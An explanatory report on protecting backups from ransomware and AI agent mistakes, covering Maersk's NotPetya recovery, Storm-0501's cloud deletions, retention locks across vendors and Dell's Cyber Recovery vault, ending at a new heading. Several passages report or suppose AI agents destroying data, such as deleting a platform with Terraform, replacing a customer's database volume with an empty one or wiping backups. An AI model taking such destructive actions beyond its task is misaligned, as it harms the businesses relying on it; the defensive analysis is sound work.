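A domain controller is a server that holds Active Directory, the directory of a Windows network's users, machines and their permissions. It checks passwords when people log in and distributes security settings to the machines. Without any domain controller, staff may have intact files and working servers but no accounts to use them with.

Many machines need domain controllers, so a company cannot easily isolate them and attackers find them useful. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that attackers breached a domain controller in more than 78% of the human-operated attacks it covers.

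Maersk had more than a hundred domain controllers, each with a copy of the directory. Andy Greenberg, a Wired writer who investigated the attack for his book *Sandworm*, told the podcast Darknet Diaries that Maersk had planned for the loss of any one of them, since the others would take over, but not for the loss of all of them at once.

NotPetya attacked each domain controller separately over the ordinary network. Replication would have spread a file deletion from one controller to the next, but it did not spread this damage. The copies failed together because the controllers all ran Windows, stayed online and accepted the same administrators' credentials.

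### Ghana or Lagos

Greenberg says the surviving domain controller was in a data centre in Ghana, where a blackout had taken it offline before NotPetya could reach it. The link from Ghana was too slow to send the data to Maersk's recovery centre in Maidenhead, near London, and the Ghanaian staff had no British visas. They flew to Nigeria and handed the data to colleagues, who carried it to England.

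Two Maersk executives place the server in Lagos, Nigeria. Banks says that a 48-hour power cut had taken it offline, and that a local administrator removed the hard drive and travelled with it on the company jet. Andy Powell, who became Maersk's security chief in 2018, also names Lagos in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* (2019), though he says the drive went to Copenhagen. Lagos looks more likely because Banks was at the company during the attack and Powell named the city six years before Banks did. The handover in Nigeria may explain the disagreement over the location. In all three accounts, a power cut saved the copy.

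While the power was off, no command from Maersk's network could switch the server back on, so it had an unplanned hardware gap. If the power had returned while NotPetya was still spreading, the server would probably have rejoined the network and been lost like the others. Taking out the drive also meant that staff did not have to connect the server to a network that might still be infected. CloudNordic blames that kind of connection for its loss.

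The copy was probably no more than two days old, if Banks is right about the length of the power cut. Powell says that restoring Active Directory took nine days, and that companies should aim for 24 hours because they cannot repair anything else until it works.

### How much the luck was worth

In Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*, Powell calls the Lagos server the only reason Maersk could recover and says, "We were lucky." Banks thinks the server shortened the recovery by up to four weeks, which implies that Maersk could have rebuilt without it.

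Accounts of Maersk's other backups also differ. Jack Rhysider, the host of Darknet Diaries, says they were all wiped. According to Banks, the storage network, the mainframes and the Linux machines escaped infection, so Maersk could still restore from backups, but the index of what each backup contained was on an infected server. Banks was closer to the events, and his version fits Powell's remark that Maersk had no copy of its Active Directory, since a company can have good backups of its business data and none of its directory. A disconnected copy therefore needs to include the directory, the backup index and any encryption keys, or staff may be unable to use the rest.

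A simple calculation shows how little Maersk could have counted on such luck. Suppose that a company has 100 domain controllers and that each is offline for 0.1% of the year, or about nine hours, at independent times. The chance that at least one is offline at a given moment is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If each controller is offline for 1% of the year, the chance that at least one is offline rises to about 63%. Both figures are illustrative and somewhat high, because the controller also has to stay offline until somebody stops the attack. Better power supplies make this kind of rescue less likely, and with a backup generator Maersk might have lost the copy.

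Maersk first estimated the cost of the attack at $200–300 million in its *Interim Report Q2 2017* (2017). Banks now puts it at $700 million, excluding lost revenue. Keeping one domain controller's data on an unplugged drive would have cost almost nothing by comparison.

### What carries over to an agent's mistake

CloudNordic's arrangement would be as dangerous with a well-meaning agent as it was with criminals, because a backup system can reach the same copies whatever the motive of the person or program using it. For example, an IT team might ask an agent to free some space and give it the backup administrator's login. If the agent set the retention period to zero days, believing that zero meant "no limit", the software could treat every copy as expired and delete all of them, in every store it manages.

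Dormancy matters less when the threat is an agent's mistake. Attackers can wait for a backup store to come online, but an agent's mistake isn't timed to the connection. If a store is connected for one hour a day, the mistake will usually happen while it is disconnected. A timed connection therefore protects better against mistakes than against patient attackers. The exception is an agent that runs the backup job itself, because it works while the store is connected. A faulty clean-up script that an agent has scheduled to run every hour would also reach the store within a day.

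A company also cannot count on different operating systems to protect it. NotPetya ran only on Windows, so Maersk's Linux machines survived even though they were online. But an agent with credentials for both systems can send a delete command to either.

Replication behaves differently when an agent deletes user accounts by mistake, because the domain controllers copy the deletion to one another. Microsoft's *How to restore deleted user accounts and their group memberships* notes that most large-scale deletions are accidental. Its usual remedy is a recycle bin for directory entries. Where that is not available, staff look for a domain controller that has not yet received the deletion and stop it from accepting changes. If they cannot do this by command at once, they unplug it from the network until they can. They then raise the version numbers of the missing accounts on that controller, so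 that the other controllers accept the old entries in place of the deletion. This deliberately repeats what happened by accident in Lagos, but it works only if somebody notices the deletion before every controller has received it.

Restoring is also simpler after an agent's mistake than after an attack. After an attack, staff have to check the backup for malware, and Idaho National Laboratory warns that copies made after NotPetya had altered a machine would hamper that machine's recovery. Copies from before an agent's mistake are normally sound, and staff can reconnect the store once they have stopped the agent and revoked its credentials. If the agent had been writing wrong values into a database for weeks, however, recent copies would contain the errors too, and staff would need a copy from before the errors began.

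## Storm-0501, 2025: cloud backups deleted with the owner's own privileges

Storm-0501, a criminal group that extorts money from companies, destroyed one company's cloud data with the cloud's own delete commands, whereas the attackers at CloudNordic and Maersk relied on malware. The commands worked because they came from an account with the highest privileges, and an agent with such an account could issue the same ones. Retention locks, the main alternative to disconnecting a backup, protected some of the storage from deletion.

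### What the intruders deleted

Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (27 August 2025) describes an attack on a large, unnamed enterprise with several subsidiaries. The intruders already controlled part of its internal network and looked for a way into its accounts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A second sign-in check kept them out of several privileged accounts. They then found a software account that had the highest administrative role and no second check set up. Companies may well run their agents under accounts like this.

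The intruders made themselves owners of the company's Azure subscriptions. They located the data and backups, identified which protections covered them, and copied the data to their own servers. Then they deleted disk snapshots, virtual machine restore points, storage accounts and backup containers.

Azure resource locks and immutability policies blocked some of these deletions. A resource lock prevents accidental deletion, but a privileged user can remove it. An immutability policy is Azure's name for a retention lock. The intruders removed several of each and continued deleting. They encrypted the remaining data with their own key, then deleted the key. Azure keeps deleted keys for 90 days by default, so the owner could still recover the key. The intruders then demanded a ransom over Microsoft Teams. Microsoft does not report how much data the company permanently lost.

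### What the storage checks on a delete request

Amazon's storage service, S3, shows how a retention lock works. S3 keeps each file as an object, and AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that locking works only where S3 also keeps old versions. Saving a new file under an existing name adds a version and leaves the earlier one in place. Each version has its own retain-until date. What happens on a delete request depends on how the request is worded:

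1. If the request names a particular version, S3 checks that version's date and any legal hold on it (a lock without an end date). If either still applies, S3 refuses the request and the version stays.
2. If the request names only the file, S3 reports success and places a delete marker on top. The file seems to be gone, but the locked version is still underneath.

An agent that deletes a backup in the second way would report success, and staff who looked for the file would not see it. They might give up on an intact copy, as Lemkin nearly did at Replit, so they should list the older versions before deciding that anything is lost.

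The date is normally a fixed period after the version was created, so a copy made on 1 June with a 30-day lock is safe until 1 July. S3 also offers a rolling lock, which keeps the date a set period ahead, say 30 days, for as long as it is on. Switching it off fixes the date at 30 days from that moment, so an intruder would still have to wait a month before deleting the copy.

### Who can remove a lock

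S3 can lock a stored version in two modes. In governance mode, most users cannot delete a locked version, but a user with a special permission can override the lock by adding a flag to the request. In compliance mode, nobody can delete the version or shorten its lock period, including the root user, the login with full power over the account. In both modes, anyone allowed to set a lock period can lengthen it. Any user with the relevant permission can remove a legal hold.

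In governance mode, Amazon's website adds the override flag by default, so a person with the override permission only has to click "delete". An agent using the API would have to add the flag itself, which makes an accidental deletion less likely. Railway had the opposite weakness, with a safeguard on its website but not in its API. Governance mode would do little against Storm-0501, since an intruder who owns the account can usually grant itself the permission.

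Other vendors make the same distinction under different names. The table draws on documentation from Microsoft and AWS, Google Cloud's *Bucket Lock*, NetApp's *SnapLock feature in ONTAP 9* and Snowflake's *Backups for disaster recovery and immutable storage*. NetApp makes storage systems that companies run themselves, and Snowflake runs a cloud service for storing and analysing data.

| Vendor | What is locked | A privileged user can override | Nobody can override before the date |
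|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Objects in S3 | Governance mode | Compliance mode |
| AWS | Backup vaults | Governance mode | Compliance mode, after a cooling-off period of at least three days |
| Microsoft | Files in Azure storage | Unlocked policy | Locked policy |
| Google Cloud | Storage buckets | Retention policy left unlocked | Locked retention policy |
| NetApp | Storage volumes | SnapLock Enterprise | SnapLock Compliance |
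| Snowflake | Database backups | Backup without a retention lock | Backup with a retention lock |

An unlocked policy rejects deletions while it exists, but a user with the right access can shorten or delete it. Microsoft's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data* warns that "Unlocked policies don't provide delete protection." Microsoft recommends locking a policy within about 24 hours and using the unlocked state only for short tests. Nobody can delete a locked policy, so the company had presumably not locked the ones that Storm-0501 removed.

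AWS's backup vaults have a similar problem. According to AWS's documentation, a vault's status reads "Locked: true" even during the cooling-off period, when the customer can still remove the lock. An administrator has to check a separate field, the lock date, to see whether the lock has become permanent.

### Moving the clock

A lock that ends on 1 July expires early if somebody sets the storage system's clock to 2 July. Cloud customers cannot set their provider's clock, so this is mostly a risk for companies that run their own storage.

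NetApp's systems measure retention with a separate clock that no administrator can move forward. In older releases, an administrator could set it only once. Newer releases allow a reset only when the system holds no locked volumes or snapshots, according to NetApp's *Initialize the Compliance Clock*, so a reset cannot release existing locks. The clock stops during a power cut and resumes where it left off, which NetApp's *Why is there a time difference between system clock and SnapLock Compliance* gives as one reason it runs late. As a result, the system keeps data slightly longer than required. Dell's *System clock and compliance clock* describes a similar clock on PowerScale storage that even the root user cannot change.

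Veeam's backup software can store locked copies on a Linux server. According to Veeam's *How Immutability Works*, the software checks for clock tampering every ten minutes by comparing how far the system clock has moved with how far it should have moved, and also with the hardware clock. If the difference exceeds 24 hours, the software stops removing locks until an administrator resets the check. It also stops adding locks, so new backups stay unlocked until then. Switching the server off for more than 24 hours has the same effect, which makes this lock awkward to use on a store that is powered down between weekly backups.

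False time signals sent over the network are a smaller danger. Veeam explains that a running server normally corrects its clock in small steps, so an attacker would need months or years to shift it by weeks. The attacker's realistic opportunity comes when the server restarts. Veeam's simplest remedy is to rely on the server's own clock, because an error of a few minutes does not matter when the shortest lock lasts seven days.

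A test in StarWind's *Veeam hardened Linux repository part 3* released locked backups by changing the clock, but this required full administrator rights on the storage server. Those rights would also have let the tester format the disks. On a company's own hardware, a lock's protection therefore depends on who can log in to the storage server, and an agent that maintains servers may have that login.

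### The case for locks instead of disconnection

Snowflake argues that locked backups are especially useful to companies that use agents. An agent needs broad permissions to do useful work, and those permissions often cover the ordinary backups in the same account. If no user, role or agent can delete the locked copies, a company can let an agent change its tables and still recover from a mistake. Snowflake made its locked backups generally available in December 2025 and says they hold even against an attacker with the platform's top administrator roles (*General availability of WORM backups*, 2025). Snowflake is selling the feature, but the argument follows from how a lock works and applies to any vendor's locked backups.

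Locked copies stay online, so a company can add a new one every few minutes and staff can start a restore at once. AWS (for its backup vaults) and Microsoft don't charge extra for the lock itself. A nightly copy outside the volume, locked in a mode that nobody could override, would have limited PocketOS's loss to about a day of bookings, compared with up to a week for a drive that staff connected weekly.

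A lock also works during a backup, when a faulty script can reach a store that is otherwise disconnected.

All of this depends on the lock being in the right mode. Take the earlier calculation, where *c* is the yearly chance that one actor tries to delete all three copies, and let *m* be the chance that the lock on one copy is in a mode the actor can override. Leaving out the tiny risk of three independent failures, the yearly risk of losing everything is

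*c* × (*m* + (1 − *m*) × 0.01)

With *c* at 0.5% and *m* at 5%, this is about 0.030%, or one in 3,400. The risk is about 17 times lower than with three reachable copies, but nearly six times higher than with a lock that is certain to hold. The 5% is illustrative. The same formula applies to a hardware gap if *m* is the chance that somebody has left the cable plugged in.

### Wrong modes and damaged data

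Companies do get the mode wrong, sometimes through their backup software. On Veeam's user forum, jgrote reports in *Is Azure Storage Blob Immutable Backups Snake Oil?* that backups set up according to the instructions had a policy and a retention date in Azure, but the policy was unlocked. The access the software used to set the policy was also enough to remove it. A company can check its own setup by locking a small test file for one day, then trying to delete the file and its lock with the company's most powerful login.

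Even a perfect lock preserves any errors in the data the company backs up. Suppose that locks last 14 days and an agent writes wrong prices into a database for 20 days before anyone notices. Every copy still locked contains errors, and the backup software may have deleted the sound copies as soon as their locks expired.

*Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends keeping backups for a fixed time instead of keeping a fixed number of them. If a company keeps only the latest 30 copies of a daily backup and an agent stuck in a loop runs the backup job 30 times in an hour, the new copies replace a month of history. The NCSC's example schedule keeps daily copies for a month and monthly copies for a year.

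Locks can also preserve data that nobody wants. In February 2025, Ganczarczyk asked Microsoft's support forum how to delete a storage account whose data was locked until March 2034, and learned that it was impossible (*Azure Remove completely storage account with locked policy*, 2025). AWS warns that a backup set to "Always" in a permanently locked vault will stay there and cost money forever. An agent could lock data for ten years instead of one by typing 3,650 days in place of 365. Azure accepts up to 146,000 days, or 400 years.

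To allow for such mistakes, the NCSC suggests that the service refuse all destructive requests from the customer's accounts and that the customer authorise exceptions through a separate channel agreed in advance. This is close to the confirmation that Crane wanted, but an attacker might get around the lock through whoever answers that channel for the provider.

### Destroying the key

An intruder can make a locked backup unusable by encrypting it and then deleting the key. Storm-0501 tried this, but Azure keeps deleted keys for 90 days, so the data could be recovered. That period may not be guaranteed, since Microsoft also advises customers to turn on "purge protection" to prevent immediate and irreversible deletion of keys.

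Google Cloud closes this route for locked storage by blocking the destruction of a key while data encrypted with it is still under retention. AWS offers what it calls logically air-gapped vaults, which are locked in compliance mode by default. They can use keys that AWS owns, which a customer's login should not be able to destroy. The NCSC suggests that backup services offer customers an offline copy of the key, for example a master key printed on paper and kept in a safe. This is possible only if the service lets the customer have the key.

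### Losing the whole account

Depending on the provider, closing an account can delete the locked data in it. According to AWS, the only way to delete an object in compliance mode early is to delete the AWS account. When a customer closes an account with a locked backup vault, AWS keeps the contents for 90 days and then deletes them despite the lock. Azure blocks deletion of a storage account that contains locked data, but the ordinary contract terms apply if the customer stops paying. Google Cloud blocks deletion of a project that contains a locked bucket, but a project owner can remove the block. Snowflake does not let anyone drop an account with unexpired locked backups.

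A provider can also cut off an account by mistake. On 19 May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's production account (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026, *Incident Report*). Google restored access to the account at 22:29 UTC, about 20 minutes after Railway's first alarm, but the machines were still stopped and the disks inaccessible. The last disks did not come back until 23:54. Railway says the whole outage lasted about eight hours.

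Railway also runs services on Amazon's cloud and on its own hardware, and at first these kept working. But the system that supplied Railway's network with routes to them ran on Google Cloud. Once the network's stored copy of those routes expired, every service on Railway became unreachable, including those still running.

Google's suspension of Railway's account deleted nothing, but customers could not reach their database backups because the dashboard and the API were both offline, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026). A lock on the backups would not have helped. InfoQ quotes a customer who made an emergency move to Azure, which is possible during an outage only with a copy of the data somewhere else, such as on a drive in the office.

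At least one customer had problems for well over eight hours. siriuswitje (2026) reported in *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* that during recovery attempts, Railway's AI agent had attached a new, empty volume to a database in place of the original. A week later, the customer was still asking for a restore. Railway staff then confirmed that the original 433 MiB of data was intact and that the database would not start because the outage had corrupted its transaction log. They advised taking a backup before the repair, but the customer's cheaper plan did not allow backups.

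In a worse incident in 2024, Google Cloud deleted infrastructure belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with 615,000 members, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). The NCSC treats loss of access as seriously as deletion, because an attacker who can disable all of a customer's accounts doesn't need to destroy the backups. It recommends arranging another way to regain access beforehand, such as a passphrase on paper that the customer can read out over the phone.

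### What each one stops

The table compares a locked copy in the company's cloud account with a hardware-gapped copy on the company's own equipment. It assumes that the lock is in a mode nobody can override and that the hardware-gapped copy has no lock.

| Event | Locked copy, always online | Hardware-gapped copy |
|---|---|---|
| Delete command with the owner's privileges, between backups | The storage rejects it | The command cannot arrive |
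| The same command during a backup | The storage rejects it | The copy is lost |
| Provider suspends or closes the account | Out of reach, and possibly deleted later | Unaffected |
| Somebody destroys the encryption key | Unreadable, unless the provider protects the key | Readable, if a copy of the key is stored offline |
| Intruder copies the backup | Possible | Impossible while the store is disconnected |
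| Staff forget to connect the store for a month | Does not apply | A month out of date |
| Agent writes wrong data for weeks | The errors are locked in | The errors are copied too |

For a company worried mainly about an agent's mistakes, a lock is the better first purchase. It costs little, covers the most common kind of accident, including accidents during a backup, and gives a more recent copy. A hardware gap is worth adding because everything that can defeat a lock, from a closed account to a stolen administrator login, works through a connection. Locking the disconnected copy as well protects it during the access window, when the gap does not. Dell's Cyber Recovery vault combines locked copies with an intermittent connection, but software controls that connection.

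## Dell's Cyber Recovery vault: a replication link that software opens and closes

Dell's PowerProtect Cyber Recovery keeps copies of a company's backups in a separate, secured room called the vault. A network cable runs from the company's production systems to the vault, but the port at the vault's end is normally off. Software inside the vault turns the port on to take in new data, then turns it off.

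Dell calls this software-controlled link a logical air gap because the cable stays plugged in. Its solution guide (Dell, 2022) defines "air-gapped" as physically isolated but also applies the word to a vault whose port is turned off, so buyers have to check which meaning applies when they read "air gap" in Dell's material.

Production and the vault each contain a Data Domain, Dell's storage system for backups. The one in production holds the company's ordinary backups, and the one in the vault holds copies of them. A server in the vault, called the management host, runs the software that controls the port.

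### One cycle

A cycle normally runs once a day, after the production backup has finished, as Dell (2022) explains in a paper on the vault's daily operation. It goes as follows:

1. The schedule on the management host starts a job.
2. The software turns on the vault's replication port, along with the replication context, a setting that pairs a directory tree in production with one in the vault.
3. The production Data Domain sends whatever has changed since the last cycle, over a link that carries nothing else.
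4. The software turns the port off.
5. The software makes a point-in-time copy of the replica, inside the vault.
6. It puts a retention lock on every file in that copy.
7. If the company has installed CyberSense, a scanning program, it checks the copy for signs of corruption.

A Dell reference architecture (2022) offers replication, copying, locking and scanning as a single scheduled action. That document is four years old, but the mechanism seems not to have changed. *Data Domain*, a Dell support note last edited in January 2026, describes the port being switched on and off in the same way. According to the note, other work continues while the vault is closed, because the management host reaches the storage through a second port that is always on.

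### Why the copy comes after the replication

Each replication cycle updates the vault's replica to match production, including any damage to the data. Suppose the nightly backup runs at 22:00 on Monday and the vault copies it at 02:00 on Tuesday. At 16:00 on Tuesday, an agent deletes the live database and every backup file on the production Data Domain. At 02:00 on Wednesday, the vault opens the link on schedule, and replication deletes the same files from the replica.

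Tuesday's locked copy still has them. It sits in a different directory tree, which replication does not touch, and its lock prevents deletion. The company can restore its data as of 22:00 on Monday, so its recovery point is 18 hours.

Dell says each production tree needs at least three trees in the vault: one to receive the replication, one for locked copies, and one for writable copies that staff use in tests. If the software locked the replica, it could not accept the next day's changes. Without a separate locked copy, the vault would hold only a replica that is up to a day behind.

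Closing the port before the copying, locking and scanning also helps, because a scan can take a long time. Dell warns that if one is still running when the next day's scan is due to start, the new scan fails. A link that stayed open until the scan finished could be open for most of the day.

With one cycle a day and seven copies, a company can go back about seven days. Dell says companies typically keep copies for a week to a month. If a mistake goes unnoticed for longer than the company keeps its copies, the last sound copy may have expired.

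CyberSense is meant to reveal damage sooner. It compares the contents of files across successive backups, looking for mass deletions, encryption and other suspicious changes. Dell says it finds corruption with "up to 99.5 percent confidence", but that figure is for ransomware, and Dell doesn't give a false-alarm rate with it. CyberSense would probably raise an alert if an agent emptied a folder, but probably not if the agent entered plausible wrong prices, because those changes look like ordinary work.

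### Who can open the link

Production systems have no command for opening the vault's replication port. The management host is inside the vault, and in Dell's basic design the only links to production are the replication cable and an optional line for outgoing reports. An agent with full control of the production Data Domain could wipe that system and stop replication from its end, but it could not turn on the vault's port. At CloudNordic, by contrast, the backup systems were on the same management network as everything else.

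Dell also advises against extending the production network's user directory into the vault. The vault can have its own small directory or use local logins, but either way its passwords must be unique. An agent that has found a production administrator's password then can't use it to log in to the vault.

This gives the vault one of the two properties of a hardware gap, since no command from the protected network can make the connection. The vault lacks the other property, physical disconnection, so an error in its software or a malicious person inside the vault can turn the port on without touching a cable.

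A jump host, which is a server in the vault that accepts logins from production so staff can manage the vault from their desks, also weakens the first property. Dell says that for the highest security the software should be accessible only from a keyboard and mouse attached to the management host, but it supports the jump host for companies that find this impractical. An agent on an administrator's workstation could find the jump host's password as easily as the PocketOS agent found a token. With an administrator's login to the vault software, it could start a cycle at any hour. A second sign-in check would make this harder, but Dell makes it optional.

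### The enforced window and the manual stop

Dell's software can enforce a replication window, which limits how long a cycle may keep copying. If replication runs past the limit, the software stops it.

The limit matters because damage in production can hold the link open. Suppose an agent recompresses 100 TB of backups to save space. Every recompressed file counts as changed, and copying them all to the vault at 10 gigabits per second (Gb/s) would take more than 22 hours. With a three-hour limit, the port closes before the copy finishes. The company gets no new copy that day but keeps the earlier ones, and the failed job alerts staff that something has changed.

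If the limit is too tight, a company may lose its newest copy on a busy day even when nothing is wrong. At 10 Gb/s, a three-hour limit allows up to 13.5 TB of changes. Dell lists setting the window too short as one way an insider could sabotage the vault, along with changing a daily schedule to a monthly one and reducing the retention period for future copies. An agent asked to tidy up the vault's settings could make any of these changes by mistake.

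Dell recommends investigating cycles that run much longer or shorter than usual. A much longer cycle may mean that something has encrypted production data, and a much shorter one may mean that data has disappeared or that backups are failing.

Staff can also close the vault by hand. According to Dell, a security officer or administrator who suspects a breach can "secure" the vault, and the software then skips all replication, even scheduled jobs. In the example above, securing the vault before 02:00 on Wednesday would have saved the replica as well as the locked copies.

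### The exposure fraction

The exposure fraction is the share of all time during which the store is connected. For a link that opens only to copy changes, it depends on the amount of changed data *D* in bytes, the link speed *R* in bits per second, and the time between cycles *T* in seconds:

*f* = 8*D* / (*R* × *T*)

The 8 converts bytes to bits. Copying 10 TB of daily changes over a 10 Gb/s link takes 8 × 10¹³ / 10¹⁰ = 8,000 seconds, or 2 hours 13 minutes. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the exposure fraction is 9.3%. Dell recommends 10 Gb/s and supports up to 25 Gb/s. At 25 Gb/s, the time falls to 53 minutes and the fraction to 3.7%.

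| Changes per day | Open at 10 Gb/s | Share of the day | Open at 25 Gb/s | Share of the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 13 min | 0.9% | 5 min | 0.4% |
| 10 TB | 2 h 13 min | 9.3% | 53 min | 3.7% |
| 50 TB | 11 h 7 min | 46% | 4 h 27 min | 19% |
| 100 TB | 22 h 13 min | 93% | 8 h 53 min | 37% |

These are minimum times, because no link carries data at its full rated speed. At half that speed, the link stays open twice as long. The times also depend on how much data the production system sends, which may be less than the amount users changed, because Data Domain transfers only new data segments.

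This calculation leaves out some periods of connection. The first cycle has to copy everything, which takes about 44 hours for 200 TB at 10 Gb/s. A company with several schedules has to add up their connection times if they don't overlap. Dell's software supports up to 32 policies, each with its own schedule. If all 32 held the link open for 15 minutes a day at different times, it would be open for eight hours a day. Returning data to production after a disaster also needs a connection, when the production network is least trustworthy.

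### Accidents and persistent actors

If an agent makes a mistake at a random moment and the mistake takes only a few seconds, the link will be open with probability *f*, which is a little less than one in ten when the vault receives 10 TB a day at 10 Gb/s. The real chance may be lower, because the vault usually connects at night and many agents work while their users do. It might be higher for an agent that runs overnight maintenance.

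Anything that lasts longer has a better chance. If the link opens once in every period *T*, for a time *w*, and some activity lasts for a time *L*, the two overlap with probability

(*w* + *L*) / *T*

up to a maximum of 1. An activity that lasts one hour meets the 2-hour-13-minute window with probability 13%, and one that lasts eight hours with probability 43%. Anything active for 21 hours 47 minutes or more is certain to meet it. This covers both the faulty clean-up script described earlier and an intruder who stays for a day.

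Shorter, more frequent cycles do not change the exposure much. If the company copied the same 10 TB in 24 hourly portions, each would take about five and a half minutes. The link would still be open 9.3% of the time. The recovery point would improve, but anything active for an hour would be certain to encounter an open link.

The earlier formula for a lock in the wrong mode also works for a timed link, with *f* in place of *m*. The table uses the same illustrative figures of a 0.5% yearly chance that one actor tries to delete all three copies and a 5% chance that the lock is in a mode the actor can override. It assumes the worst case for the open link, where an actor in production can delete whatever is behind it.

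| Protection of the third copy | Yearly risk of losing everything, from a brief mistake | The same, from an actor active for a full day |
|---|---|---|
| Timed link only | 0.051% | 0.5% |
| Lock only | 0.030% | 0.030% |
| Timed link and lock | 0.0073% | 0.030% |

Adding the timed link to the lock cuts the risk from a brief mistake to about a quarter. The timing does not help against an actor who stays for a day, so the company depends on the lock and on limits to what can pass through the open link. Dell strongly recommends the lock but does not require it, so a customer can run the vault without it, as in the first row of the table.

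### What can pass through an open link

Dell recommends using a firewall to limit the link to replication traffic. If the firewall works, a delete command issued in production does not reach the vault, but replication copies the resulting changes to the vault's replica. An agent active in production all day could still harm the vault through such changes.

| What happens in production | What arrives in the vault | What limits the harm |
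|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes backup files | The replica loses the same files | Earlier locked copies |
| An agent writes wrong data for weeks | Each new copy contains the errors | Copies from before the first error, if any remain |
| An agent rewrites most of the data every day | Far more data than usual, which fills the storage | The enforced window and alerts about free space |
| An agent switches off the production backups | Little or nothing new | Staff who notice that cycles have become very short |
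| Somebody alters a software update meant for the vault | The altered update | Staff who check the file before installing it |

Combining replication with locks leaves the vault vulnerable to running out of storage. If the vault locks each copy for 30 days in the strict mode that Dell recommends, nobody can delete useless data before the lock expires. Once the storage is full, new copies fail. Dell advises adding capacity when the storage is 80% full, but a few days of unusual changes can use up the rest before new hardware arrives.

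Software updates are the one kind of production data that staff deliberately run inside the vault. Dell recommends copying them into a dedicated directory tree, replicating that tree, scanning it with CyberSense, and checking each file's hash, a short value computed from its contents, before installation. The hash check works only if staff get the correct hash from a source the agent could not have edited.

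Dell advises against deep packet inspection on the replication link because it is expensive and slows the copying. Without it, the firewall checks where traffic comes from and which service it is for, but not the data inside.

### The cloud versions

Dell also sells the vault as software that runs on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. In the Amazon version, the storage system runs on a virtual machine, with no dedicated cable to disconnect. The Cyber Recovery software opens and closes access by editing the rules in network access control lists, which apply to a whole section of the customer's network, and in security groups, which apply to single machines.

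These rules belong to the customer's Amazon account, so anyone with enough rights there can edit them through Amazon's own management system, bypassing the vault's software. An agent with an administrator's credentials for the account could open the gap or delete the vault's machines and storage. Chandramouli and Hibbard's advice to keep such copies in a separate account is therefore more important here than for a vault in a locked room, where the agent would need somebody to let it in.

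For Google's cloud, Dell supplies a Terraform template that creates the vault's networks, firewall rules and machines. An agent used Terraform to delete the DataTalks.Club platform. If a machine that an agent uses held the vault's state file and credentials for the account, one `terraform destroy` could delete the vault too, except for anything protected by a permanent lock or Google's deletion protection.

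In all three clouds, staff manage the vault through a jump host, so access cannot be limited to an attached keyboard.

### What stays connected or trusted

Even with the replication port off, a vault in its own room may have other connections.

Besides the replication link, the vault's most common connection is outgoing email. The management host can send job reports and alerts to a mail server in production, and the software can also email usage data to Dell. Dell recommends restricting this connection to outgoing traffic with a firewall or a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. Anyone who can read the mailbox that receives the reports, including an agent that sorts the IT department's email, can learn when the vault's jobs finish.

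The vault also needs an accurate clock, or its locks may not work properly. Dell has seen the clocks of ordinary servers drift by 24 hours or more. Dell suggests either a time source inside the vault or access to one outside, which adds another connection to control.

Every cycle triggers an alert that the network port is down, which Dell describes as intended behaviour. Customers can stop it only by disabling all alerts, which Dell advises against. Staff who see the same harmless message every day learn to ignore it. A port that stays on after a cycle is more dangerous, and in that case the daily message would presumably not appear.

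### Current versions and security flaws

Dell released version 19.22 of the Cyber Recovery software in November 2025 and added updates in February 2026, according to the revision history in its *PowerProtect Data Manager 19.22 for Cyber Recovery User Guide* (2025). Version 20.2 of Data Manager, Dell's backup software, dates from June 2026 (Dell, 2026), and Dell publishes a guide to using that version with the vault.

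The most serious recent flaws are in Data Domain, the storage system at both ends of the link. Dell's *DSA-2026-278* (2026), a security advisory published on 2 July and revised until 31 August, describes two flaws that each score 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Either one could let a remote attacker take complete control of the system without a password. They affect versions 7.7.1.0 to 8.7, and Dell fixed them in version 8.8 and in updates to its long-term releases.

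A flaw of this kind undermines the separation between production and the vault because both ends run the same software. An intruder who used it to take over the production Data Domain could try it again on the vault's Data Domain when the link opened. Dell does not say which network service contains the flaws, so it is unclear whether a firewall that admits only replication traffic would block the attempt. An intruder with full control of the vault's storage might also be able to bypass the locks.

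Vaults tend to receive fixes late. Dell says that patching is less urgent there than in production because the vault is isolated, and that companies normally patch vaults monthly or quarterly. With the link open for 2 hours 13 minutes a day, a vault that waits 90 days for a fix is connected for about 200 hours while unpatched. Isolation justifies some delay, but if attackers can exploit a flaw without a password, a company would do better to secure the vault by hand until staff have installed the update. The only drawback is that the vault misses the copies due in the meantime.

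The software that controls the port has had flaws too. Dell's *DSA-2022-196* (2022) describes one, also rated 9.8, that could have let an attacker without a password alter the packaged programs that make up the vault's software. Dell's *DSA-2025-113* (2025) covers versions 19.13.0 to 19.19.0, and Dell's *DSA-2025-440* (2025) lists flaws in components from other suppliers, including one catalogued in 2012. According to Dell's *Cyber Recovery*, upgrades in version 19.21 could leave temporary default user accounts in place, which Dell corrected in 19.22. These flaws are harder to exploit than the ones in Data Domain because an attacker must first reach the management host, but a jump host may provide that access.

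Attackers look for weaknesses in recovery products. Dell's *DSA-2026-079* (2026) reports limited attacks on a different product, RecoverPoint for Virtual Machines, through a password built into the software.

### Checking that the gap exists

A connected cable looks the same whether its port is on or off, so nobody can confirm the isolation by sight, as they could with an unplugged cable. Isolation that depends on configuration can be absent without anyone knowing. Anthropic reported in September 2026, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that a misconfiguration had connected supposedly simulated test environments to the internet.

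Dell recommends regularly comparing the vault's settings with the original configuration and checking the room for cables mistakenly plugged into the vault's equipment. A company can also test the gap by trying to connect from the production side to the vault's replication address when the port should be off. The attempt should fail. Staff should repeat the test at irregular hours and after every upgrade, because one failed attempt shows only that the port was off at that moment.

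## Silent Brick Max Air and tape: storage disconnected after each backup

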